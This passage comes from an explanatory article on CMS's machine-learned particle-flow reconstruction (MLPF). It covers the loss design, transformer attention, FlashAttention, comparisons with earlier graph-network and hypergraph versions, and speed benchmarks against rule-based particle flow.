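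Hypergraph methods do learn this. A hypergraph is a network of points in which one link can join any number of points. Kakati, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *HGPflow*, use the tracks and clusters as points and treat each particle as a link that joins the ones it produced. The network fills in a table with one row per element and one column per possible particle. For a cluster i and a particle a, the entry is the fraction of the cluster's energy that came from the particle:

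I(i,a) = E(i,a) / E(i)

In the pion example, the row for the 32 GeV cluster would contain 0.625 for the pion and 0.375 for the neutron. A normalisation step makes the entries in each cluster's row add up to 1, so the method cannot count any energy twice. It estimates the neutron's energy by multiplying each cluster's energy by the neutron's fraction of that cluster and adding the results, which here gives 0.375 × 32 = 12 GeV. For the pion, it uses the track's momentum instead. A final stage identifies each particle's type and can correct its energy.

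This flexibility makes training more complicated. Nobody knows in advance how many particles an event contains, so the table has spare columns, and the network gives each column a score for whether it represents a real particle. The columns for neutral particles have no natural order, so the training program has to find the best way to pair them with the true particles before it can calculate an error. The network also fills in the table over 12 rounds of refinement. None of this is necessary in MLPF, because every target particle already has a fixed place.

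Kakati and colleagues tested HGPflow on simulated proton collisions in an LHC-like detector and on electron–positron collisions in the CLIC detector. It did better than both rule-based particle flow and MLPF on most measures. However, the MLPF they tested was an earlier version that used a graph neural network, unlike the current one. The training events had hundreds of inputs, while a CMS event with pileup has thousands. The results are a good reason to take shared clusters seriously, but they do not show that HGPflow would outperform the current MLPF in CMS.

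Kakati and colleagues divide each event into small regions and train their network on one region at a time. This saves memory, and it also addresses a physics concern. Many collisions produce two jets in opposite directions, and a network trained on whole events could learn to use one jet to predict the other. Its output would then depend partly on the processes in its training data, which is undesirable in a tool that physicists use to look for new processes. The concern applies to MLPF, which is trained on whole events, although its mixture of three training processes probably reduces the risk without eliminating it. Dividing an event can split a particle's deposits between two regions, but the CMS developers consider the idea worth investigating.

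They defend primary elements mainly on practical grounds. They found that assigning each particle to one element made the training stable, and the method works for any number of particles. In the CLIC study, Pata and colleagues praised an earlier hypergraph method for its results on single jets, but they wanted to see it work on full events with a realistic amount of computing. HGPflow has since worked on full events, at least smaller ones. The computation needed at CMS's level of pileup remains the stronger argument for MLPF's simpler approach. A direct comparison would require training both methods on the same CMS events.

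### How training scores the output

The training program summarises the network's errors in one number, the loss, and adjusts the network to make it smaller. MLPF's loss is a sum over all the tracks and clusters in an event:

L = Σ [β × L(existence) + L(type) + L(momentum)]

The existence term measures how well the network predicts whether an element has a particle assigned to it. The network outputs a probability p that it does, and the term is the binary cross entropy, which equals −ln p if there is a particle and −ln(1 − p) if there is none. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. When there is a particle, p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, p = 0.5 gives 0.69 and p = 0.01 gives 4.6.

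Cross entropy also trains the network to output probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that 30% of the clusters that look like the one in the pion example contain a hidden neutral particle, and that the network cannot tell which ones. Assigning all of them a probability of 0.3 gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.61, while assigning 0.01 gives 1.39. PF makes the same decision by comparing the excess energy with a fixed limit, whereas MLPF learns from the simulation how often such an excess comes from a real particle.

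The type term measures whether the network chose the right kind of particle. Some kinds, such as muons, are much rarer than others, and a network could achieve a low average error while neglecting them. The developers therefore use focal loss, a modified cross entropy that concentrates on difficult cases. The documentation of Kornia, an open-source library for computer vision, gives the formula, written here with k for the exponent:

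L(focal) = −α × (1 − p)^k × ln p

Here p is the probability the network gave to the correct type, and α is an optional weight for each type. The factor (1 − p)^k reduces the loss for examples the network already classifies well. Kornia sets k to 2 by default, as does Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.focal_loss*, which notes that the method comes from object detection in images. With k = 2 and no extra weight, a probability of 0.9 for the correct type gives a loss of 0.001, and a probability of 0.1 gives 1.87. The loss is therefore about 1,800 times as large for the difficult example as for the easy one, compared with 22 times under ordinary cross entropy.

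The momentum term covers the particle's transverse momentum, energy and direction. The network does not predict the first two directly. It predicts how they differ from the measurement of the primary element, as logarithms:

pT′ = ln(pT(target) / pT(primary))

E′ = ln(E(target) / E(primary))

For the 12 GeV neutron assigned to the 32 GeV cluster, E′ is ln(12/32), or about −0.98. If the network predicts −0.90, the predicted energy is 32 × e^(−0.90), or 13.0 GeV. For a well-measured track, the correct E′ is close to zero, so the network has little to correct. The logarithm also makes errors at different energies comparable. A 1,200 GeV particle in a 3,200 GeV cluster has the same E′ as the neutron. If the network predicted energies directly, an 8% error would be about 1 GeV for the neutron and about 100 GeV for the other particle, and the second error would count 10,000 times as much when squared.

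The full momentum term adds the squares of the differences, written Δ, between the predicted and correct values:

L(momentum) = √pT × [(ΔpT′)² + (ΔE′)²] + δ × [(Δη)² + (Δ sin φ)² + (Δ cos φ)²]

The sine and cosine change smoothly with direction, even where the angle φ jumps from 360 degrees back to zero. That jump gives nearly identical directions, such as 359 and 1 degrees, very different values of φ. Using both functions also distinguishes directions such as 30 and 150 degrees, which have the same sine.

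The factor √pT, where pT is the particle's true transverse momentum, partly reverses the effect of the logarithms. Without it, a 10% error on a 1 GeV particle would count as much as a 10% error on a 100 GeV particle, although the second error changes a jet's momentum 100 times as much. With it, the error on the 100 GeV particle counts ten times as much. The developers found that this improved both the jet energy resolution and the jet energy scale, which is the average ratio of measured to true jet momentum.

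When the input is ambiguous, minimizing squared errors leads the network to predict an average of the possible answers. Suppose clusters like the one in the example contain an 8 GeV neutral particle as often as an 18 GeV one, and the network cannot distinguish the two cases. If both cases have the same weight, the loss is smallest at the average of the two logarithms, which corresponds to 12 GeV, so the network would predict 12 GeV every time and never be correct. For the CLIC detector, Pata and colleagues instead used the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors and so limits the influence of extreme cases.

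The constants β and δ balance the parts of the loss. The preprint gives two values for β, 10 and then 0.01, one of which may belong to a different constant. The values differ by a factor of 1,000, so anyone repeating the training should take the weights from the published code.

The loss does not directly require the energies to add up. If the network predicts 20 GeV for the pion's track and 15 GeV for the cluster, the total is 35 GeV, although the calorimeter measured 32 GeV. The loss penalises the error on the neutron but not the inconsistent total. PF checks such totals explicitly, and HGPflow's normalisation prevents clusters from contributing more energy than they contain. MLPF has to learn from examples that the energies of neighbouring elements are related.

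The loss also has no terms for jets or missing transverse momentum, even though most physicists will use these quantities. In *Progress towards an improved particle-flow algorithm at CMS with machine learning*, Pata, Mokhtar and colleagues added whole-event terms to the loss of an earlier version, based on a graph neural network, to try to improve both quantities, but the version without these terms performed best. This may be because an error in an event's total does little to identify which of thousands of outputs caused it, while the particle-by-particle loss gives each output its own correction.

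## How does the network turn tracks and clusters into particles?

MLPF is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but it processes the tracks and clusters of an event instead of the words of a text. Its central operation, attention, makes the result for each track or cluster depend on all the others. CERN describes this as a replacement for PF's rule-based linking stage. Training determines how strongly each track or cluster influences the others.

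The network processes an event of about 5,000 elements in a single pass. It converts each element into a list of 256 numbers, updates these lists three times using attention, and then predicts either one particle or none from each list.

### Converting measurements into vectors

For each track, the network receives about two dozen quantities, including the transverse momentum, charge, number of hits and closest point to the beam line. They also include the track's direction at its start and the directions of the points where it should reach the ECAL and the HCAL, which PF uses for linking. If the existing software considers the track a possible muon, the network also receives the number of hits in the muon chambers.

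The inputs for each cluster include its position, its energy in the ECAL or HCAL, a corrected energy with an uncertainty, the time of the signal, and the number of hits. Other inputs describe the cluster's shape, including its width in each layer of the calorimeter. Shape is useful because a photon usually produces a narrower cascade than a hadron, and two particles in one cluster can make it wider than one would.

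Some inputs repeat the same information. The network receives a track's angle to the beam as η, as θ and as 90° − θ. Near the beam line, a small change in θ corresponds to a large change in η, so different forms may be easier to use in different parts of the detector. The developers don't expect the repetition to cause harm, because the network can ignore unhelpful inputs.

*Reconstruct everything everywhere all at once* (2026), which proposes a model for future colliders, describes an alternative called HitPF. It still needs tracks, but it takes individual calorimeter hits instead of ready-made clusters.

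A small feedforward network converts each element's measurements into a vector, a list of 256 numbers that have no fixed meaning individually. It multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, sets negative results to zero, and repeats this in its next layer. Tracks and clusters have different inputs, so each kind has its own network. Both networks produce vectors of the same length, which lets later stages treat tracks and clusters alike.

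This first step, the embedding, processes each element separately. In the earlier example of a 20 GeV pion track and a 32 GeV cluster, the cluster's vector contains no information about the track yet.

### How attention relates a track to a cluster

Attention starts by calculating three shorter vectors from each element's vector: a query, a key and a value. Each comes from multiplying the element's vector by a table of weights that the network learned in training. The queries and keys determine how much influence one element has on another, and the values carry the information that passes between them. If the tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values with one row per element, the formulas are:

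A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = A × V

Here d is the length of each query and key, which is 16 in MLPF. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of elements, obtained by multiplying one element's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding the results. Sums of many terms tend to be large, so the formula divides them by √16 = 4. The softmax then turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1 in each row:

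A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,k)), summed over all elements k

Suppose an event had only three elements, and the 32 GeV cluster's row contained scores of 3 for the pion's track, 2 for the cluster itself and −2 for a distant photon cluster. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 0.14, so the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The cluster's output is then mostly the track's value vector, with a smaller contribution from its own and almost none from the photon cluster's.

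In a real event, the network has to learn to give the few relevant elements much higher scores than the rest. If the other 5,000 elements all had a score of 0, a track with a score of 3 would receive only 0.4% of the weight. It would need a score of about 8.5 to receive half.

A large weight between a track and a cluster can indicate that the track points at the cluster, as a link does in PF. Weights can also represent relations that PF has no rule for, such as a pattern of nearby deposits that often accompanies a neutron. But the weights have no direct physical meaning. A weight of 0.73 does not mean that the pion supplied 73% of the cluster's energy, as an entry in HGPflow's table would. The weight from the track to the cluster can also differ from the weight in the other direction, because queries and keys come from different tables.

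This makes MLPF's decisions harder to trace than PF's. Singh (2026) warns in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, that attention weights alone do not reliably show how a network reaches its result. A physicist can trace a false neutral particle in PF to a particular link and energy comparison, but in MLPF a large attention weight can at most suggest the cause of such an error.

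Each layer performs 16 of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own tables of weights. Each head outputs 16 numbers, and the outputs combine into a new vector of 256. One head might respond mainly to distance and another to differences in energy. These roles emerge in training if they are useful, without anyone assigning them.

A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a feedforward network, which processes each element's updated vector separately. After the attention layer, the 32 GeV cluster's vector contains information about the 20 GeV track, so the feedforward network can compare the two energies. Several blocks in a row allow calculations with more steps. For example, the first block could add up the energies of all the clusters around a track, and the second could pass the total back to each cluster.

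Attention does not depend on the order of the elements, which suits detector data because tracks and clusters have no natural order. The same learned weights work for any number of elements, so the network needs no fixed event size. The network gets an element's position in the detector only from the input features, and the CMS developers suggest that extra features based on η and φ might help it separate nearby elements.

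### Two encoders, six outputs and one threshold

MLPF has two stacks of three transformer blocks, called encoders. Both start from the same embedded elements but have their own weights. One produces the vectors used to decide whether an element corresponds to a particle and what kind it is, while the other produces those used to calculate the particle's momentum. Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction for new detector geometries in future colliders* that this separation lets developers freeze the layers for one task if it stops improving or starts to overfit, and continue training the other.

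Six small feedforward networks convert the final vectors into predictions. Two use the classification encoder. One gives the probability that the element has a particle assigned to it, and the other gives a probability for each particle type. The remaining four use the momentum encoder and predict the transverse momentum, η, the sine and cosine of φ, and the energy. Close to the beam line, beyond the reach of the tracker, both MLPF and PF label deposits only as electromagnetic or hadronic.

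In the pion example, the network might give the track a probability of 0.99 and the cluster a probability of 0.7. MLPF keeps every element with a probability above 0.5 and assigns it the most likely type. It would therefore output a charged hadron for the track and a neutral hadron for the cluster, with an energy of 12 GeV if the momentum outputs are correct.

The threshold discards some of the information in the probabilities. Suppose an event contains ten clusters like this one, and seven hide a 12 GeV particle. If the network gives each cluster a probability of 0.7, MLPF keeps all ten and adds 120 GeV instead of the correct 84 GeV. If only three hide a particle and the network gives each cluster a probability of 0.3, MLPF drops all ten and loses 36 GeV. Later corrections to jet energies can compensate for such errors on average, but not in individual jets.

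MLPF therefore also has a sharp threshold. A tiny change in the input can move a probability from 0.49 to 0.51 and make a 12 GeV particle appear, much as a small change in calorimeter energy can in PF. But MLPF calculates a probability first, so a physicist could see that the decision was close or choose another threshold.

### Why the attention weights take up so much memory

An event with 5,000 elements has 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million attention weights per head, or 400 million per layer with 16 heads. Storing these weights at two bytes each takes 0.8 GB, while the vectors that the layer updates take about 2.6 MB at the same precision.

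A program can delete one layer's weights before it starts the next during inference, but during training it normally keeps them all because it uses them again to calculate how to adjust the network. Storing the weights for the six layers of the two encoders would take 4.8 GB per event. With 64 events in progress, as in the CMS timing test, storing even one layer's weights per event would take 51 GB, more than twice the memory of the GPU in that test.

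Moving the weights in and out of memory also takes time. A GPU has a large main memory and a small amount of much faster memory on the chip. Nvidia's A100 has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which transfers up to 2 TB per second, and 192 KB of fast memory next to each of its 108 processing units, with a combined speed of about 19 TB per second (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). The standard method writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. The processing units spend much of this time waiting for data.

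### How FlashAttention avoids storing them

FlashAttention calculates the same result without writing the full table of weights to main memory. It divides the queries, keys and values into small blocks, loads a few blocks into the fast memory, calculates their contribution to the output, and moves on to the next blocks.

Each softmax weight depends on a sum over all 5,000 elements, which is complete only after the program has processed the last block. Dao and colleagues solve this problem with running totals. For each query, the program keeps the highest score so far, m, and two sums over the scores s: one of the exponentials exp(s − m), and one of the same exponentials multiplied by the values. When it finds a higher score, it rescales both sums to match the new m.

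Suppose the first block contains scores of 3 and 2, with values of 20 and 32. The program subtracts the highest score, 3, from each score before taking exponentials, which gives 1 and 0.368. The exponentials sum to 1.368, and the values weighted by them sum to 20 + 0.368 × 32 = 31.8. The next block contains scores of 4 and 1, with values of 10 and 5. The highest score is now 4, so the program multiplies both old sums by e^(3−4), or 0.368, and adds the new terms. The sums become 1.553 and 21.9, and dividing the second by the first gives 14.1. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives the same answer. The program can discard each block's scores after updating the sums, because it needs only the running totals.

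During training, the program recalculates the weights block by block when it needs them again. This takes extra arithmetic but saves time overall. In a test by Dao and colleagues on the attention layers of GPT-2, an early language model, FlashAttention needed 13% more calculations than the standard method but moved 4.4 GB of data to and from main memory instead of 40.3 GB, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

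FlashAttention computes attention exactly, apart from the usual rounding error. MLPF runs the attention step in half precision, with two bytes per number, and the rest of the network in full precision.

Dao and colleagues prove that the method needs extra memory proportional to the number of elements N, but still performs a number of calculations proportional to N². The summary of *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* therefore goes too far when it states that the model avoids quadratic scaling "in runtime and memory". The claim is correct for memory, and run time can also grow slowly while the GPU has spare capacity.

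In MLPF, calculating the scores and applying the weights takes roughly 2 × 25 million × 256, or about 13 billion, multiplications per layer, which makes 77 billion for the six layers. The rest of the network uses each of its 5.1 million parameters about once per element, adding about 26 billion. The part that grows quadratically therefore already accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic. Doubling the event from 5,000 to 10,000 elements would multiply the total by about 3.5, from about 100 billion multiplications to about 360 billion.

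### Size and training

With 5.1 million parameters, MLPF is similar in size to the transformer CMS uses to identify which type of quark produced a jet. For electron–positron collisions, Mokhtar and colleagues used a model with 52 million parameters and vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of 256. The CMS developers saw no benefit from adding more attention layers to their model.

The developers trained the network on eight AMD MI250X GPUs of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Training took ten epochs (passes through the training events) of about six hours each, for a total of about two and a half days and roughly 480 GPU-hours. Each MI250X card contains two chips, and a LUMI node has four cards, so the "eight GPUs" may be the eight chips of a single node. They chose AMD hardware because it was available, and they confirmed that training works equally well on Nvidia GPUs.

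The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the parameters, fell smoothly from 0.002 to 0.0002, so the network changed quickly at first and more slowly towards the end. The developers made these adjustments with LAMB, a method designed for processing many examples at once. The loss fell steadily on both the training events and the separate validation events, with no sign that the network was memorising its examples, and further training brought no improvement.

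A training run this short can be repeated when the detector or the simulation changes. Its length does not include the computing time for simulating the events or for the earlier trials that led to this design.

### The first version and locality-sensitive hashing

Since 2021, MLPF has followed the same overall plan: it embeds the elements, passes information between them, and produces one output per element. The main change has been in how it passes the information. The version that Pata and colleagues published in 2021 was a graph neural network with 1.5 million trainable parameters. Such a network treats elements as points, links some of them, and updates each point using the points linked to it.

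The developers wanted the network to learn which elements to link without comparing every pair, so they used locality-sensitive hashing, a method for sorting similar items into the same group. The network first gives each element a position in an abstract space, and training adjusts these positions so that related elements tend to be close together. The program then multiplies each position by a fixed set of random directions and assigns the element to a bin according to which of the results and their negatives is largest.

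With two random directions, for example, there are four bins. An element with results of 0.9 and −0.3 gives the list 0.9, −0.3, −0.9, 0.3. The first entry is the largest, so the element goes into bin 1. A nearby element with results of 0.8 and −0.2 also goes into bin 1. An element elsewhere, with results of −0.1 and −0.7, gives −0.1, −0.7, 0.1, 0.7 and goes into bin 4. The program assigns these bins without comparing the elements with each other.

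Looking for links only within each bin reduces the computation. An event with 1,000 elements has a million possible pairs, counting both directions and each element's pairing with itself. If the program divides the event into ten bins of 100, each bin has 10,000 pairs, for a total of 100,000. With a fixed bin size, doubling the number of elements doubles the number of bins, so the number of pairs only doubles.

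The disadvantage is that a layer cannot pass information between a track and its cluster when they fall in different bins. PF has a similar limitation because it processes each block separately. In the graph network, later layers can form different bins, so related elements separated in one layer may share a bin in a later one.

Pata and colleagues tested the 2021 version on a simplified simulation of a detector similar to CMS, with an average of 200 pileup collisions. They trained it on 40,000 events with top quark pairs and compared it with the simulation program's own basic form of particle flow in multijet events, which the network had not been trained on. The results for neutral hadrons were slightly better in most respects:

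| Neutral hadrons, 2021 test | Rule-based particle flow | MLPF |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (fraction found) | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| Misidentification rate | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| Relative energy resolution | 0.350 | 0.323 |
| Resolution in η | 0.050 | 0.058 |

Out of 1,000 neutral hadrons, MLPF missed 92 and the rule-based algorithm missed 117. The developers chose the network's probability threshold so that both methods had the same misidentification rate, so MLPF did not find more particles by accepting more false ones. For charged hadrons, the two methods had the same efficiency because both depended on the simulated tracks.

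These figures are weak evidence of how MLPF would compare with the real CMS algorithm. The simplified simulation left out cascades in the calorimeters, radiation from electrons and collisions with atomic nuclei, which cause many of the problems PF's rules address. It also supplied the identity of electrons and muons directly. The test did show that a network could reconstruct a whole event with thousands of elements about as well as a simple set of rules.

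### From copying PF to learning from the simulation

CMS then tried the method with its own detailed simulation and software. In *Machine Learning for Particle Flow Reconstruction at CMS*, Pata, Duarte and colleagues (2022) trained the first CMS version of the graph network to reproduce the output of PF. They knew this would prevent the network from becoming more accurate than PF, but it gave them a well-understood target and let them test whether the later CMS programs could work with the network's particles.

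The network reproduced most distributions of particles and jets well. It differed from PF in the number of electrons and in neutral hadrons below 10 GeV. It also produced too many events with very large missing transverse momentum, especially in multijet events, which it was not trained on. Pata and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few energetic neutral particles. Only 40,000 of the simulated events were full collisions with pileup, and the other 2.4 million each contained a single particle.

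For the next CMS version, in 2023, Pata and colleagues trained the network to reproduce simulated particles instead of PF's output. Its measurements of neutral hadrons' transverse momentum had about half the spread around the true value that PF's had. For clusters above 10 GeV, it also found essentially all the neutral hadrons, with a lower misidentification rate than PF. However, its jets were only broadly comparable with PF's, and large errors in missing transverse momentum were still more common than with PF. The better neutral-hadron measurements may have had little effect on jets partly because neutral hadrons carry only about a tenth of an average jet's energy.

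The largest improvement came from the study of the proposed CLIC detector, also in 2023. Its electron–positron collisions are much simpler, with about 50 to 500 tracks and clusters per event. Pata and colleagues improved the jet resolution by up to 50% over Pandora, the standard rule-based program for such detectors. They measured this in top quark events with ten additional background interactions, a combination the network had not seen in training.

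The improvement over Pandora appeared only after an extensive search for the best settings, such as the number and size of the layers. The search used 96 GPUs and took about 5,000 GPU-hours for the graph network alone. This suggests that earlier versions did less well partly because of their settings. The 50% improvement may not apply to CMS, because its events contain many more overlapping particles and it uses different rules.

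### Why CMS moved to exact attention

The CLIC study also compared the graph network with a transformer. The graph network performed clearly better, although both models had about five million parameters and had gone through a similar search for the best settings. The 2023 transformer used only an approximation of attention, which explains why a transformer was later chosen for CMS despite this result.

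The approximation changes the order of multiplication. Ordinary attention multiplies the queries by the keys, which produces the table of N × N scores, and then applies the result to the values. If the softmax were not in between, a program could multiply the keys by the values first. That would produce only a small table, whose size does not depend on N. The approximate method replaces the softmax with a set of random projections that give nearly the same weights and allow this order:

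output ≈ Q′ × (K′ᵀ × V)

Here Q′ and K′ are the queries and keys after the random projections. Memory and computation then grow only in proportion to N. But Singh notes that the approximation weakens sharp attention patterns, in which a few elements receive nearly all the weight. Particle flow probably depends on such patterns, because a track usually belongs to one or two clusters out of thousands. This may explain why the approximate transformer performed worse, though Pata and colleagues did not test this.

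The sorting in locality-sensitive hashing takes time, which according to Singh offsets much of the theoretical saving. Dao and colleagues criticized approximate methods more broadly, arguing that many reduce the number of calculations but don't run faster in practice because they do little to reduce the time the GPU spends moving data. FlashAttention reduced that time for exact attention, which weakened the case for approximations.

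Mokhtar and colleagues tested exact attention on CLIC events in 2025, using FlashAttention-2, a later version of the method. The transformer reached a much lower training loss than the hashing-based graph network in the same time. FlashAttention-2 alone made training about twice as fast. The transformer also needed fewer custom layers, and GPU manufacturers and software developers were already optimising its standard operations for other uses.

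These CLIC events average about 140 elements, which gives only 20,000 pairs per head, so comparing every pair takes little computation. Mokhtar and colleagues reported that training with exact attention was feasible for larger events, with 5,000 to 10,000 particles, but they compared it with the graph network only on the small events. The evidence that exact attention is more accurate therefore comes from much simpler collisions than those in CMS.

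The same study showed that a trained network can be adapted to another detector. Mokhtar and colleagues trained the transformer on CLIC events, then continued training it on simulated events from CLD, a detector proposed for a future circular electron–positron collider. The adapted network matched rule-based particle flow on jets and missing transverse momentum with 100,000 CLD events, while a network trained from scratch needed at least a million. The two detectors have similar designs, which makes the adaptation easier, but their magnetic fields differ by a factor of two.

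For CMS, the developers kept most of the earlier MLPF design but replaced the graph layers with exact attention. The network therefore depends on a fast implementation of FlashAttention. Ready-made versions exist for most GPUs released after 2020, and developers can compile it themselves for some older ones. On a CPU, the program uses ordinary matrix multiplication instead, which gives the same particles within numerical precision but is much slower and requires storing the full table of attention weights.

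## How much faster is it, and compared with what?

MLPF took about 20 milliseconds per event on a graphics processor in the published CMS test, and PF took about 110 milliseconds on ordinary processors, so MLPF was about 5.5 times as fast. This ratio compares programs on different kinds of chip and covers only one step of the reconstruction, so it is a poor guide to how much faster CMS could process its data overall.

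### How the developers ran the test

The developers first built the network into the CMS offline software. They saved the trained network in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which stores its parameters and sequence of calculations, and the CMS software loads the file with ONNX Runtime. One configuration setting switches between PF and MLPF and leaves the rest of the reconstruction unchanged, so both timings are for the same task.

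The test machine had two Intel Xeon Platinum 8360Y processors and one Nvidia L4 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Together the processors can run 144 threads, or independent sequences of instructions, at once. The developers ran eight reconstruction jobs in parallel with eight threads each. Each thread worked on its own event and sent it to the network separately, so 64 threads shared the L4. PF ran entirely on the Xeons. The test used simulated multijet events with 55 to 75 pileup collisions, the same range as in training.

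The timer measured how long a thread spent in the PF or MLPF step. For MLPF, that included preparing the event, copying it to the GPU, running the network, copying the results back, converting them into particles and storing them. Timing the network alone would have left out the copying, which can offset much of the time a GPU saves.

*Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* gives the averages as 0.02 seconds for the machine-learned algorithm and 0.11 seconds for PF. If the developers rounded both to the nearest hundredth, the exact ratio could be anywhere between 4.2 and 7.7. The PF time covers the whole algorithm, including the decisions that turn linked elements into particles, although CERN's newsletter describes the 110 milliseconds as the time for the linking step.

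The 20 milliseconds is described as a median in the paper's abstract but as an average in the main text. The distinction probably makes little difference for MLPF, because its times vary little between events, but it could matter for PF. If nine out of ten events take 100 milliseconds each and the other takes 400, the median is 100 milliseconds but the average is 130, and the average determines how much computing time a large data set needs.

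The 64 threads used less than 10 GB of the L4's memory, or roughly 150 MB each, which is possible because FlashAttention does not store the full table of attention weights. At that rate, the card could hold about 160 events at once, slightly more than the 144 threads the machine can run. The test used only 5–10% of the GPU's computing capacity on average, which the developers attribute to the network's small size.

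### "Tens of times faster"

The published benchmark does not support some news reports that MLPF is tens of times faster than PF. Even a tenfold speedup would require MLPF to finish in 11 milliseconds. The official announcements give no figure for the speedup. The CMS Collaboration calls MLPF "much faster" than PF, and CERN writes that it can fully reconstruct a collision "far more quickly than before".

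In his prize essay, Pata calls the new method computationally more efficient but doesn't say by how much. Physicists had previously applied such networks to single jets. The factor of up to 50 in the essay is the increase in detail per example when his team moved to whole events, not a speedup.

### The same network without a GPU

MLPF is much slower than PF on an ordinary processor. It took a few seconds per event on one thread of an Intel Xeon Silver 4314. Three seconds would be about 27 times as long as PF's 110 milliseconds, although PF was timed on a different Xeon model.

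The amount of arithmetic explains the difference. The network needs about 100 billion multiplications for an event with 5,000 elements. Both Xeons nominally run at 2.4 billion clock cycles per second, so a thread that completes 16 multiplications per cycle would take 2.6 seconds. PF finishes in 110 milliseconds, or 264 million cycles, so it must do far less arithmetic, mainly because it skips pairs of elements that are far apart.

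MLPF is therefore the more demanding algorithm, and its speed comes from the GPU. The L4 runs it roughly 150 times as fast as a CPU thread that takes three seconds. PF cannot benefit in the same way because it lacks a complete GPU version.

ONNX Runtime currently supports FlashAttention only on Nvidia GPUs. AMD cards, like those in the LUMI supercomputer where the developers trained the network, would have to use a slower method that takes more memory. The developers note that this is a software limitation and that AMD hardware could run FlashAttention.

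### Earlier tests with different results

An earlier CMS test gave a much smaller speedup. In July 2025, Mokhtar reported about 40 milliseconds per event for MLPF and 90 for PF, which makes MLPF about 2.25 times as fast. The test used six jobs with eight threads each, and each job had one seventh of an Nvidia A100, a more powerful card than the L4.

Between the tests, MLPF became twice as fast and PF became 22% slower, going from 90 to 110 milliseconds. Together, these changes raised the ratio of PF's time to MLPF's from 2.25 to 5.5 (2.25 × 2 × 1.22 ≈ 5.5). If PF had stayed at 90 milliseconds, the ratio in 2026 would have been 4.5. The PF times probably differ because the test machines or the events were different.

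MLPF became faster even though its network grew from about 4 million parameters in the 2025 version to 5.1 million now. Part of the reason may be how the jobs shared the GPU, though neither publication tests this. An A100 can be divided into as many as seven separate parts, and a job confined to one part cannot use the others even when they are idle. On the L4, all the jobs shared the whole card, so an event could use most of it whenever the other threads were busy elsewhere.

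The 2023 CLIC study by Pata and colleagues found a far larger ratio. They ran the graph-network version of MLPF on an Nvidia RTX 2060 Super, a small consumer card with 8 GB of memory, to test it with limited resources. MLPF took 2 milliseconds per event, while Pandora, the rule-based program for CLIC, took about a second on one CPU thread.

That ratio is about 500, but Pata and colleagues warn in the caption to these results against using them to claim a 500-fold improvement. Absolute timings depend heavily on hardware and optimisation, and nobody had put much effort into making either program fast. The caption also cites an earlier test in which a heavily optimised version of rule-based particle flow took 9 milliseconds per event. That would reduce the ratio to 4.5, but this comparison is no more reliable because the two times come from different tests.

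The CMS figures also suggest that Pandora was a slow baseline. Pandora took a second to process an event with 100 charged pions, which produced about 96 tracks and 170 clusters. PF in CMS processes about 5,000 elements in 110 milliseconds. Per element, Pandora took roughly 170 times as long, although the two programs do not do exactly the same work. Pandora also crashed on events with more than about 200 particles, possibly because nobody had tuned it for events that large.

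| Test | Network | Rule-based program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC, 2023 | 2 ms on an RTX 2060 Super, 16 events at a time | about 1 s on one CPU thread | about 500 |
| CMS, 2025 | about 40 ms on one seventh of an A100 | 90 ms on CPU | 2.25 |
| CMS, 2026 | 20 ms on an L4 shared by 64 threads | 110 ms on CPU | 5.5 |
| CMS, 2026, no GPU | a few seconds on one CPU thread | 110 ms on CPU | about 0.04 |

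The last ratio assumes the network takes three seconds. The 2026 GPU test is the most relevant for CMS because it used the current network inside the CMS software and compared it with the program that CMS runs.

### The effect on the whole reconstruction

Speeding up one step helps only as much as that step contributed to the total time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, expresses this as a formula:

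S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the step's share of the original time, s is the speedup of that step, and S is the speedup of the whole process. Suppose that PF takes up 5% of the reconstruction time, a share chosen only for illustration. With s = 5.5, the formula gives:

S = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/5.5) = 1.043

Replacing PF with MLPF would make the whole reconstruction about 4% faster. If PF's 110 milliseconds are 5% of the total, each event takes 2.2 seconds, and saving 90 milliseconds reduces this to 2.11 seconds. Even if MLPF took no time, the reconstruction would be only 5.3% faster.

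| PF's share of the time | Gain from a 5.5-fold speedup | Gain if the step took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 69% | 100% |

The real share is not public. *Full event interpretation* calls it "relatively small" under Run 3 conditions and gives no percentage.

The High-Level Trigger's speed allows a rough check. The trigger takes 420 milliseconds per event and is roughly a hundred times faster than offline reconstruction, which would therefore take about 40 seconds per event. PF would account for only 0.3% of that time, and MLPF would make the whole process about 0.2% faster. This estimate is crude, because the hundredfold difference is a round number and the computers differ, but it suggests that 5% may be too high.

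Amdahl's law can also be used to estimate how much MLPF would slow processing without a GPU. In the 5% example, replacing PF's 110 milliseconds with three seconds of network time would increase the total from 2.2 to about 5.1 seconds per event. A computing centre with no suitable GPUs would lose more than half its capacity by switching to MLPF.

### Time per event and events per second

The developers call time per event a simplified metric and say the real test is the throughput of a full node, the number of events a whole computer completes in a given time. For a single CPU thread, throughput follows directly from time per event, so a thread that needs 110 milliseconds per event completes about nine events per second. A GPU can work on several events at once, so its throughput can't be calculated from the time for one event (latency) alone.

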